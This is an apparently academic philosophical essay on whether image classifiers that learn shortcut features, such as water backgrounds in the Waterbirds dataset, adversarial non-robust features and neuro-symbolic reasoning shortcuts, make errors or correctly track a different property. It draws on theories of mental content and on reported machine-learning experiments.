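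Suppose that a network uses only the background and that its output "waterbird" means waterbird. In the training set, 85.2% of its "waterbird" outputs would be true, so it would not meet the requirement that most of the objects lack the property. Its errors there would be closer to what Mendelovici calls illusions, which are regular and predictable but occur in a system that is mostly right. Her analogy is the distortion in the SAT scores of students whose first language isn't English. But if the same mixture of birds were spread evenly over the two backgrounds, the same network, unchanged, would reliably misrepresent, because only 23.2% of its "waterbird" outputs would be true.

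This shows that regular error is possible once the content is settled, but it doesn't help to settle the content. In fact, Mendelovici uses reliable misrepresentation against theories that base content on causes or correlations, including functional theories. Each of these theories picks out conditions that give a representation its content, and she argues that this makes error impossible in those conditions. But if we are always wrong about colour, we are wrong in those conditions too.

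Shea's theory is less vulnerable because it requires only a correlation that explains success. A network that used only the background would mislabel the 184 landbirds on water throughout training, and those outputs could be false even while training was giving them their content. This also answers the objection that learners could never be wrong while they were learning. But the theory cannot allow a network to be wrong about every bird during training, because a correlation with birds would then have no success to explain.

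### Taking over the meaning of a word

A different argument for error is that a person's words have the meaning they have in that person's community, a view called social externalism. In an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Someone could redescribe his belief as a true one about a wider condition that affects both joints and thighs, just as one can redescribe "waterbird" as meaning "waterbird or water background". Burge holds that the belief was about arthritis, as the man's community uses the word, and was therefore false.

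Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, extend externalism to neural networks. They argue that training can anchor the content of a network's output when people have labelled the training cases by hand. On this account, the content depends on how training connected the output to those cases and to the people who labelled them. The network can therefore represent waterbirds without an accurate way of recognising them, just as Burge's patient can think about arthritis without knowing what it is.

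They consider what happens when a labeller gives a training case the wrong label. The output's content might depend on what the person who coded the cases intended, or on a property that the cases share. The designers of Waterbirds meant waterbird, so if their intention decides the content, the output means waterbird and the towhees were a mistake. If the shared property decides it, we have to allow some exceptions, or a few towhees would prevent the output from meaning waterbird. Saul Kripke made a similar allowance for "gold", which refers to a metal even if the sample first used to introduce the word included some fool's gold.

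But the allowance for exceptions has to be small. The Waterbirds backgrounds match the labels about 95% of the time, so an allowance of 5% or slightly more would let the background qualify too. One could instead choose the property with the fewest exceptions, which would almost certainly be the bird. If the confound were perfect, though, the bird and the background would fit the labels equally well, and a few mislabelled towhees could make the background fit better. The labellers' intention would still be a reason to choose the bird.

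Burge's patient also defers to his doctor, which an image classifier may not do. He is disposed to change how he uses the word when he learns that experts use it differently. Cappelen and Dever (2024) report that some aspects of theories designed for humans are ill-suited to AI systems, and that one response is to look for more abstract versions. An abstract version of deference might leave out the patient's beliefs about doctors and keep only the change in use. A network in training meets that condition, because the algorithm moves its outputs towards the labels. Once the developers stop updating the parameters, the network no longer changes in response to anyone's correction. If deference has to continue, the network loses the meaning at that point, which seems wrong. It would be more plausible to require deference only while the network is acquiring the output's content, although the patient's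 willingness to accept correction is part of what makes Burge's verdict convincing.

A Waterbirds network's output can be false even if the network has no concepts in the demanding sense used by many philosophers, just as a register in Shea's machine can misrepresent the machine's position. These philosophers follow Gareth Evans in requiring that someone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. A network with two outputs has very little to recombine in this way, so it may not meet this requirement.

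### Whether the meaning is borrowed

If the output means "waterbird" only because the designers intended it to, the critic can object that it has that meaning only for them. Shea counts design as a source of task functions, so a network built to label waterbirds can have that task because of its design. But he excludes design from his account of underived content, because what a system was designed to do depends on the designer's mental states. He also mentions that intention may fix content more directly, as when a computer database represents whatever its programmer intends it to represent. In either case, the output "waterbird" is false for a landbird on a lake, but this doesn't show that the network has a standard of correctness independent of people's intentions.

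Learning provides a better answer, because training changed the network's internal states and not just how people interpret its outputs. In one of Shea's examples of a conflict between functions, someone uses a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating at dusk. This would give the glow worm a function by design without changing the worm. A Waterbirds network, by contrast, responds to images as it does because its earlier responses matched or failed to match the labels.

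The critic may answer that the labels came from people who already had the concept of a waterbird. The feedback that taught the child to clap also came from a parent with intentions, but Shea doesn't treat the child's function as derived from the parent's mind. His account relies on the fact that the smiles occurred and changed the child's behaviour. The labels likewise affected the network, whether or not anyone remembered the reason for choosing them. However, the child has other uses for a parent's smile, whereas nothing else an ordinary Waterbirds network does depends on whether the bird is a waterbird.

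## The case that the classifier correctly applies the concept its training fixed

A Waterbirds network that uses only the background never has to detect a bird. It has learned to tell water from land, and it can do that just as well when the bird on the lake is a sparrow. The argument that such a network makes no mistake has five steps:

1. The content of a trained output is the property that caused the response during training.
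2. When a network has learned a shortcut, that property is the proxy feature, such as a water background.
3. The same property causes the response to images from outside the training distribution.
4. Those images have the property, so the output is true of them.
5. The mistake is in our translation. We read the output as "waterbird", or as "cow" if the network responds to grass, because that was our name for the category.

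Step 1 is Dretske's causal-responsibility condition. Under that condition, a child who called rust "water" because it contains oxygen would have acquired the concept of oxygen, and would be right about the rust. The argument replaces the child with the network and the oxygen with the lake. Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims about a particular network, and experiments could show either to be false.

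This view can also meet Dretske's strict definition of information, which requires a signal to make what it indicates certain. In the training set, a water background makes a waterbird only 85.2% probable, but if the network never misreads a background, its "waterbird" output guarantees that the background is water. The view also makes prediction simpler. Anyone who thinks the output is about water can predict how the network will label a duck in a car park, while someone who thinks it is about waterbirds needs a separate account of when the network goes wrong, and that account will have to mention water.

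No philosopher seems to have defended all five steps for image classifiers. The argument combines Dretske's condition with the view of some machine-learning researchers that networks use whatever features predict the labels, and that some of these features seem strange only to people. Freiesleben (2023) concludes that networks may learn non-human concepts as well as human ones, which is compatible with the argument. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, comes closest to discussing the argument directly, and he rejects it.

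### Networks that learn from wrong labels

The best experimental support comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, although a network changes its label. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled an image of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with more confidence after researchers added faint noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such failures, which many researchers had taken for malfunctions, can come from patterns that really do correlate with the labels.

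They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some ρ > 0

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each image, so that for some γ > 0

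E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To find out whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary network, then altered each training image slightly so that this network would put it in a different class, and relabelled the image to match. They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, which relabelled every dog as a "frog", for example. They then trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

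| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal reduced ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the more convincing test. A network that learned from the visible animals would have learned to call dogs "frog", and it would have got almost every normal test image wrong. Since the new network got 43.7% of them right, the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs. Ilyas and colleagues argue that tails and ears have no special status for a classifier if other patterns predict the label just as well, and they describe adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon". According to the five-step argument,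 the network that called the panda a gibbon had detected a pattern that was present in the image and is common in pictures of gibbons.

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In one, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that the alterations were unnecessary. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to about 63% accuracy, and kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, along with the wrong labels it gave them. A new network trained on these unaltered images with those labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concludes that the labels carry information about the first network to the second, a process called distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree, but say that the second network learns the first network's features. In their example of a background shortcut, the first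 network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on this mistake will also associate green with frogs, and so will label many real frogs correctly.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a different kind of adversarial example, meant to fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. With one type of alteration, standard adversarial examples also fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time, but his fooled it only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his examples, the new network got 2.5% of the normal test images right. It had learned from the visible animals instead of the alterations, and gave 75.9% of the images the label that the rule assigned to their class.

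Step 3 of the argument seems to fail for his examples. The first network labels its image "frog", but the image apparently contains nothing that goes with frogs in other photographs, so whatever caused the trained response is probably missing. Even someone who accepts the other steps would have to count these outputs as errors. Nakkiran's figures for standard adversarial examples also cast doubt on the idea that a single property drives a response. The new network matched the normal labels on 23.7% of test images and the shifted labels on 40.4%, so it had learned something from both the visible animals and the hidden patterns.

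The fixed-rule experiment is also a problem for the functional argument. The visible animal determined each label, so if the labels set the standard, the new network was trained to call altered dogs "frog", and it is wrong when it calls a real frog "frog". The experiment is interesting because the network gives such answers, but this standard would count them as errors. A defender can reply that the alterations came from a network that had learned from real frogs with correct labels, so real frogs are part of the new network's history.

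The experiment fits both views of content. A useful feature by definition correlates with the label, and according to the functional argument, a state represents the category whose correlation with that state explains the network's success. Ilyas and colleagues do rule out the view that adversarial failures are all random malfunctions.

### Real patterns and artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, and in a shorter published version, Buckner (2020) proposes that some of these features may be artefacts, rather than real patterns in the world or noise. He defines artefacts as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed its note, but someone who understands this Doppler effect can use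 it to work out how fast the train is moving.

Buckner also discusses the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when a signal with a sudden jump is approximated by a sum of smooth waves. The sum overshoots just after the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heart recording, it might help someone time the beats but seriously mislead them if they used it to set a pacemaker's voltage. So whether an artefact misleads depends on what we take it to indicate, which supports step 5. But artefacts also raise a problem for step 1, because if the network's own processing helps to create the pattern that causes its response, the scene in the photograph may have no corresponding property for the output to be true of.

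Buckner does not think all non-robust features are artefacts. Some animals have four types of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. To tell the two kinds of feature apart, he suggests training many different networks on the same data and checking whether the same feature turns up in all of them. Standard adversarial examples do fairly well on this test, since they often fool other networks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared a wider range of training methods, including some that learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts. Non-robust features were of little use to the methods that learn without labels, and Li and colleagues conclude that these features are more like shortcuts specific to one way of training.

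A water background doesn't raise these doubts, because anyone can see it in the photograph. The five-step argument is therefore easier to defend for ordinary shortcuts than for the adversarial examples that seem at first to support it.

### A parallel from word embeddings

*Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory, 2026) defends something similar to step 5. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Word2Vec, an early program for making embeddings, learns them through prediction tasks, such as guessing a missing word from the words around it. Mallory applies a theory on which a representation's content depends on how other mechanisms use it. He argues that embeddings both describe the contexts in which words appear and direct what happens next. On this account, the embedding of "sheep" is about the word and the contexts it appears in. If "sheep" often follows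 "black" in the training text, an embedding that reflects this is accurate, even though most sheep are white. A user who reads it as a claim about the colour of sheep has mistranslated it.

The parallel supports the idea that a trained state can be accurate about something more modest than its users suppose. It does not support step 1, because Word2Vec's task was to predict words from their contexts, so a theory based on tasks already gives Mallory's result. In Waterbirds, the task was instead to match labels that depended on birds. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a language model's features represent which words occur together after its initial training on text, but that later training redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's annotations. Image labels are also annotations, so if the comparison holds, the output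 "waterbird" represents what the labellers believed about the birds.

These claims are contested. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) treats it as an open question whether language models' states represent things like grapefruits and governments or only words, and argues against explaining content by a system's history. In the abstract of an earlier talk at Umeå University, Mallory himself asks what part designers' intentions play in fixing an artefact's function.

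### Whether the network can still be wrong

An obvious objection is that the view makes error impossible, because an output that means whatever causes it is true whenever it occurs. The five-step argument avoids this, at least at first, because it ties content to the cause in training, and something else may cause the output later. Suppose "waterbird" means that the background is water and "landbird" means that it is land. Then "waterbird" is false of a sparrow in front of a blue tarpaulin, and "landbird" is false of a large gull that hides the lake behind it. Camera noise could cause either error.

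On this view, we can therefore measure the network's accuracy. Suppose it misclassifies the background in 3% of test images, whichever bird they show. Its outputs are then 97% accurate as labels for backgrounds but only 50% accurate as labels for birds, because the test set divides each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds.

It is harder than it seems to say whether the network is wrong about the tarpaulin. During training, water caused the response by producing large areas of blue, which in turn produced certain patterns of pixels. If the content is blue, the network is right about the tarpaulin, and if it is the pattern of pixels, the network is right about anything that produces that pattern. The last candidate in this series is the property of being an image that this network labels "waterbird", and if that is the content, no output could be false. The defender therefore needs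 a reason to stop at water. One reason might be that blue was useful in training only because it came from water, but the same reasoning makes the output about birds, since water was useful only because it went with waterbirds. The lamp in the example based on Shea's machine works the same way.

Dretske's definition of information offers a better reason. Suppose that every large area of blue in the training photographs was water, and let the content be the most remote fact that the blue made certain. The blue made water certain but a waterbird only 85.2% probable, so the content is water. For the actual training set, this gives the defender the standard they need, one that is not about birds and that the network can still fail to meet.

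This defence fails when the confound is perfect. If the training set had no images with mismatched birds and backgrounds, water would also have guaranteed a waterbird, so the content would be about birds, and the network would be wrong about the sparrow on the lake. The defender could reply that the match was an accident of the photographs, since no law keeps sparrows off lakes, but no law keeps tarpaulins out of forests either, so the same reply would change the content from water back to blue. The view is therefore easier to defend with the 240 exceptions in the training set than without them, even though training corrected the network on those images for following the background.

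### Whether anyone can state the concept

To claim that a network correctly applies a concept, we also need a description of the concept that does not depend on the network's answers. "The background is water" is such a description. Someone who has never seen the network's outputs can use it to sort new photographs, and we can then check whether the network's labels match. If the only available description were a list of the images that the network labels "waterbird", its labels would match the list whatever they were, and calling them correct would add no information.

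Many networks may fall between these cases. Suppose that a network scores each bird from 0 to 1 for how much it looks like a waterbird (b) and each background from 0 to 1 for how much it looks like water (g), and outputs "waterbird" when

0.4b + 0.6g > 0.5.

A sparrow on open water scores 0.6, and a gull in a forest scores 0.4. A gull with b = 0.9 on a muddy shore gets the label "waterbird" if g = 0.25 but not if g = 0.2. We can write this rule down, but the weights and the threshold come from the network. If a little more training had moved the threshold to 0.45, the concept would have changed too, and the network would have been right to call the gull a waterbird on both shores. The network could still misjudge b or g, but it could never give either of them too much weight. Yet people who say that a network has learned a shortcut mean that it gives the background too much weight.

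Descriptions of the patterns in adversarial examples are even less informative. Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, so the definition depends on which classifiers one has in mind. Saying that a network correctly detected a non-robust feature of frogs may then tell us only a little more than that something made it output "frog". However, the patterns are not completely inaccessible to people. Buckner reports an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people shown adversarial images guessed, well above chance, which labels a network would assign.

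Boge objects that talk of concepts explains nothing here. He proposes that networks develop functional concept proxies, which are structures inside a network, unlike the proxy features in images. Such a structure has the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in some task outside the set. His main example is Bau and colleagues' study of image-generating networks. When they set the values of certain units to zero, trees disappeared from the generated pictures. Other units produced flaws, such as greyish-violet smudges, and switching these off improved the pictures.

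Boge thinks it stretches the word "concept" too far to say that the network had learned the concept of a greyish-violet smudge and was applying it properly. Correlations between patterns of pixels explain the smudges equally well, and the smudges lack the connections to other meaningful representations that concepts have. He is just as sceptical of the suggestion that adversarial examples reveal concepts alien to us. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because the man had put on a little make-up, we would not explain this by attributing alien concepts to the officer. Boge concludes that the patterns networks learn have no content, which would make a shortcut output neither true nor false.

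This objection is persuasive about smudges and faint noise, but less so about backgrounds. Water is a category we already have, and if we say that the output tracks water, we can predict what the network will do with new photographs. If Shea is right about the registers in his machine, an output also doesn't need rich connections to other representations to be true or false. But Boge does give the defender a reason to claim only that the output is true of water backgrounds, and not that the network has a concept of them.

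In most cases, the defender should also stop calling the concept "narrower", because a proxy feature such as grass appears in pictures of empty fields as well as pictures of cows. A network with the narrower concept of a cow on grass would not apply the label to empty fields. The network that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep can't have been correctly applying a narrower concept of sheep, so defending its caption requires saying that the caption was not about sheep.

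## The case that training fixed no single content

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that training gave the output "waterbird" one definite content, and they differ over what that content is. A radical objection is that no fact about the network or its history determines a content, so the network is neither right nor wrong about the landbird on the lake. A milder objection is that content depends on what an interpreter wants to predict or explain, so the same output could be false on one acceptable reading and true on another.

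### Kripke's plus and quus

The radical claim draws on Kripke's argument about rules. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic objects that they may always have meant something else by "plus", a function that Kripke calls quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, define it like this:

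x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, and if they meant quus, they should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts arithmetic but asks which fact makes the word "plus" refer to addition. The person's past answers can't be that fact, because they would have been the same if the person had meant quus.

Barman and colleagues treat a language model's training distribution as a finite history of this kind, and we can treat an image classifier's the same way. Suppose every training photograph shows both a cow and grass, or neither. As with the matched Waterbirds images, four rules then fit every label: cow, grass, cow and grass, and cow or grass.

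Adding labelled photographs of cows on beaches and of empty fields would eliminate three of these rules but would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic. If none of the photographs shows snow, the labels also fit the concept "quow", which applies to cows in pictures without snow and to pine trees in pictures with it. Adding labelled photographs with snow would rule out "quow" but not other concepts like it.

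The argument therefore does not depend on bad data. It applies equally to a child learning the word "cow", so if it shows that a classifier's outputs have no definite content, it shows the same about everyone's words. Anyone who thinks that shortcut learning in particular leaves content unsettled needs a narrower argument.

Greenberg's *Thoughts Without Masters* (2010) treats Kripke's problem and the disjunction problem as separate versions of the question of what gives thoughts their content. In the story of the dog and the fox, the fox triggers the state, and the difficulty is how to justify calling this an error. In Kripke's example, nobody has given a strange answer, and the difficulty is to say what would make an answer strange.

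Kripke's own solution is that an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues point out that this works less well for a trained model, because a speaker takes part in a continuing practice, while a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. On Kripke's solution, it might matter whether developers still collect a classifier's mistakes and retrain it.

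### Content that depends on an interpreter

The milder claim has a well-known source in Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional strategy, or intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. On his view, for a system to believe something is for that belief to appear in the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour.

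On this view, belief depends on interpretation but isn't a matter of taste. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern, because many other movements would have placed the same order. He accepts that two interpretations might roughly tie for best. There would then be no fact about which is right, though it would be an objective fact that they had tied.

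A simple thermostat shows how such ties arise. We might say it believes the room is too cold, but the same device, connected to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett suggests giving it more ways to detect the temperature and respond to it, such as looking for shivering people and buying fuel. As its connections become richer, it could do fewer other jobs unchanged, until only one interpretation is practical, though he says this never rules out the others in principle.

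A Waterbirds network, with one kind of input and two outputs, is much closer to the simple thermostat. Suppose it labels every image correctly when bird and background agree, but on cue-conflict images its label matches the bird half the time and the background the other half, in no pattern that anyone can describe. Half of the test images are cue-conflict images, so "it is classifying birds" and "it is classifying backgrounds" would each predict 75% of its answers.

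The same tie can arise for a network that uses only the background. The second interpretation predicts nearly everything such a network does, but an interpreter could also say, as the functional argument allows, that the network draws a false conclusion about birds from correct evidence about water. Both interpretations predict exactly the same answers. Dennett allows us to attribute false beliefs when we can explain how they grew out of true ones, and here we can. We would normally choose between the interpretations by looking at what else the system does with its conclusion, but this network does nothing else with it.

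Frances Egan gives interpreters a different role in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. She separates the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that causes the system's behavior, from its content. On her account, a theory can fully explain how a system succeeds or fails at a task by describing the mathematical function it computes, the algorithm and structures it uses, and the regular correlations between its states and its normal surroundings. When scientists add that a state represents an edge or a fly, they supply an informal "gloss" that connects the mechanism to the ability they set out to explain.

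Egan's main example is the fly-catching frog, whose internal state might represent a fly, frog food or a small, dark, moving thing. She says the answer depends on what we are trying to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, and "small, dark, moving thing" suits an account of how its visual system works.

For a Waterbirds network, the theory would describe a function from pixel values to two scores, the parameters that training produced, and the correlation between water backgrounds and waterbirds in the training images. An ornithologist who wants to count birds would interpret the output as a claim about birds, while an engineer who wants to know which pixels matter might interpret it as a claim about water. They could still agree on every fact in the theory. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says that mental states have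 accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. If this is also true of networks, we can't say whether the network made an error until we say what we want the content for.

Not every gloss is acceptable. Egan says we could interpret a system's states as representing stock prices only if they followed the market. The label "waterbird" doesn't follow the market, so nobody could justify reading it as a claim about stock prices.

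Egan also challenges the theory behind the functional argument for error. By Shea's test, the frog's state represents a nutritious flying object, because the state's correlation with such objects directly explains the frog's feeding. In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), a comment on Shea's book, Egan replies that small dark moving things cause the state just as objectively as nutritious flying objects do, and that the frog exploits both correlations. The explanation that mentions food is simpler once we describe the task as getting food, but the preference for simple explanations is the theorist's. Similarly, a classifier's success at labelling cows depends as much on its output's correlation with grass as on its output's correlation with cows.

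Shea's answer, which Egan quotes, is that explanatory relations are objective and that other sciences assume this too. Egan seems right that both correlations are real. But her argument takes the frog's task as given, and in Waterbirds the task does much to determine the content. An interpreter may have reasons to talk about backgrounds, but whatever the interpreter's purpose, training corrected the model towards the bird on the 240 mismatched images.

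Egan's account may share the problem she finds in Shea's. She allows that a device's states represent the numbers in the function it computes, but Facchin (2021), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that these mathematical contents are neither determinate nor naturalistic. Kripke's sceptic could add that an adding machine's finite record of sums also fits quus. In her précis, Egan says that there is little point in asking whether a system's structures really represent particular vectors, and that the description is justified if it captures how the system's causes are organised.

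### A case where the ambiguity can be proved

In neuro-symbolic learning, we can prove that the training objective doesn't distinguish between different sets of concepts. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network that identifies concepts in the input with explicit rules that derive the label from those concepts. In a standard exercise, the network identifies the digits in two handwritten images and a rule adds them, but the training data give only the sum.

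Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training set but differs from the true assignment. If p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to concepts c for input x, then the probability of label y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c from which the rule derives y.

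Only the total matters, so moving probability from one suitable c to another doesn't change the likelihood.

Suppose images of a 3 and a 7 are labelled with their sum, 10. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) lists nine pairs of digits with this sum, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). A network that assigns a probability of 1 to any of these pairs also gives the label a probability of 1, so its loss is −ln 1 = 0. It can therefore output (8, 2) for every pair that adds up to 10 without any penalty. With nine possible outputs for each of the nine pairs, there are 9⁹, or about 387 million, ways to interpret the pairs with no loss, and only one is correct.

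More data may not settle which concepts a network learns. Marconato and colleagues consider three binary concepts, where the label says whether an odd number of them are 1. There are eight combinations, four for each label. Even if the training set contains all eight, the network can replace each with any of the four that share its label and still predict every label correctly, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 solutions. If it has to judge each concept separately, only four remain, which are the true one and three that reverse two of the concepts. If it also has to use the same rule for all three concepts, only the true one remains.

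The digit example also depends on the network's structure. To answer (8, 2) both for the pair 3 and 7 and for the pair 4 and 6, the network has to process the two images together. Suppose instead that a single network labels each image separately and gives all images of a given digit the same label. Two 4s then get the same label, and the labels must add up to 8, so each label must be 4. The same argument works for every digit if the training set includes a pair of that digit.

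Marconato and colleagues tested this on three neuro-symbolic systems, using training sets that contained every combination of concepts. For each task, they collected 30 nearly optimal models of each system. On digit addition, between 82.9% and 100% of the models had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. On the three-concept task, all of them had learned one. When the researchers made the network treat each concept separately, no models learned a shortcut.

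This remedy fails when the training set leaves out enough combinations. If the only pairs are 4 + 8 and 2 + 8, a network can read 8 as 9, 4 as 3 and 2 as 1 and still get both sums right. In a version of the task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, the three systems scored between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits, even though they read the digits separately. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds.)

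Galván-López and colleagues give the network one labelled image of each digit, along with altered copies, to help it choose among the combinations of digits that fit a sum. The network compares new images with these examples, and training favours the combination that fits the sum and resembles the examples. On the task with few pairs, this raised digit accuracy from 27% to 96%. The older method also got only 5% of the sums right on new kinds of pairs, so it hardly shows a network getting correct answers from wrong concepts.

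Their results on small sudoku boards are a clearer case. The system has to classify four-by-four boards of handwritten digits as valid or invalid. Without the labelled images, it classified 76% of boards correctly but only 32% of the digits. With the labelled images, it classified 90% of boards and 99% of digits correctly.

A labelled image helps when it doesn't contain the ambiguity it is meant to remove. An image of an 8 shows nothing to suggest a 3. One labelled photograph of an albatross over the sea would not help with Waterbirds, because it is an equally good example of a waterbird and of a water background. The developers would need to label an image that shows one without the other.

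The proof also assumes that each input has a true assignment of concepts, and a reasoning shortcut is defined as a departure from it. A sceptic can ask why the network should be judged by that assignment, even for handwritten digits, where the assumption seems harmless. A valid sudoku board stays valid if all its 1s and 3s are swapped, so a network that calls every 1 "3" and every 3 "1" may have distinguished the digits perfectly and only named them differently. The definition counts this as a shortcut, but one could equally say that the network's "3" means 1.

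With addition, the reply that the network just uses different names is less plausible, because the rule treats the output "8" as the number eight. If the network outputs "8" for an image of a 3, it seems to have made a definite mistake that the sum hides. So the proof shows that the likelihood cannot distinguish between the solutions, but not that the network's outputs have no content. Someone who thinks shortcut failures are errors could use the same proof to explain why training doesn't remove them.

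### Natural properties

In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis replied to Kripke's argument by claiming that some properties are better candidates for meaning than others because they are more natural, in the sense that the things that share them really resemble one another. If a person's use of a word fits several properties equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. Addition is more natural than quus, whose rule changes arbitrarily at 57, so "plus" means addition. The speaker doesn't need to know this, because for Lewis naturalness itself helps determine what a word means.

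*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) is an attempt to describe this kind of regularity mathematically, using symmetries to characterise list functions that extend in a rule-like way. Addition has a comparable regularity, since raising x by 1 always raises x + y by 1. Quus lacks it, because 56 quus 1 is 57 but 57 quus 1 is 5.

If Lewis is right, a finite training set can fix a content, and we can ignore "quow". His principle is much less useful for real shortcuts, because the proxy feature is usually a natural property too. Cows and grasses are both biological kinds, and resemblance doesn't make either a clearly better candidate. Symmetry doesn't separate them either, since mirroring a photograph preserves both the cow and the grass.

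In Waterbirds, naturalness might even favour the background. Water is a standard example of a natural kind, whereas the designers defined waterbirds as a list of seabirds and waterfowl, grouped by where they live. Naturalness does count against "waterbird or water background", since a bird and a lake need not have anything in common.

### Definite dispositions

Another reply is that even if the training data don't settle how an image should be labeled, the trained network's parameters determine a label for every image it could receive, including every photograph of a cow on a beach. Barman and colleagues say that a concept covers an unlimited range of future uses, which no finite history can capture. But an image classifier has only finitely many possible inputs, because each of the numbers that make up an ordinary digital photograph takes one of 256 values.

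Networks trained on ambiguous data can still differ in which features they rely on. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that sorts cats from dogs and conforms equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. The paper uses the example to show the limits of crediting a network with a rule because its outputs conform to it, and proposes looking at the causal structure that explains those outputs. If we showed the network a cat with round pupils, or examined its internal processing, we could find that it relies on ears even though the training data never required it to.

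We can predict a network's answers from its dispositions, but its dispositions don't determine which answers are mistakes, for the reasons that defeat the crude dispositional theory. In Barman and colleagues' experiments with addition, the models were almost perfect on numbers as long as those in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six published remedies did not eliminate the collapse, although many extended the range over which the models succeeded. We count a model's answers to the long sums as errors because we judge them by the rules of addition, but if its dispositions fixed what it meant by "+", the same answers would be correct values of some other function.

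Greenberg proposes that having a belief that involves a concept means being responsible to that concept's standard, and a thinker can be responsible to a standard it is unable to meet. On such a view, a network could be wrong about a landbird on a lake even if it was disposed to label every landbird on water "waterbird". But it would need to be responsible to the standard for waterbirds, and we could not tell from a complete list of its answers whether it was.

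## Whether the property that controls the response is the one represented

The argument that a shortcut failure is a correct use of another concept assumes that the proxy feature controls the network's response and that the output represents whatever controls that response. Researchers have tested the first assumption by altering images and recording the network's answers, and have found that proxy features often influence the answers but seldom control them completely. The second is harder to test, because people and animals can detect one thing through another.

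### What a cue-conflict test can separate

In a cue-conflict test, researchers show a network inputs in which the intended category and the proxy feature point to different labels. For a Waterbirds network, these could be a sparrow on a lake and a gull in a forest. If the network makes no mistakes, each of the four candidate contents predicts a different pair of answers. A network with a concept of waterbirds would answer "landbird" for the sparrow and "waterbird" for the gull, and one with a concept of water backgrounds would do the reverse. A network with the narrower concept would answer "landbird" for both, and one with the wider concept would answer "waterbird" for both. The test needs both kinds of image because the sparrow alone can't separate a concept of water backgrounds from the wider concept.

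But a network that misidentifies birds can give the same answers as one that correctly detects water. So we can use the test to find which property controls the answers, but not which property they represent, unless the property that controls an answer determines what it represents.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test of this kind compares shape with texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to make 1,280 combinations,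 including a cat with elephant skin. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

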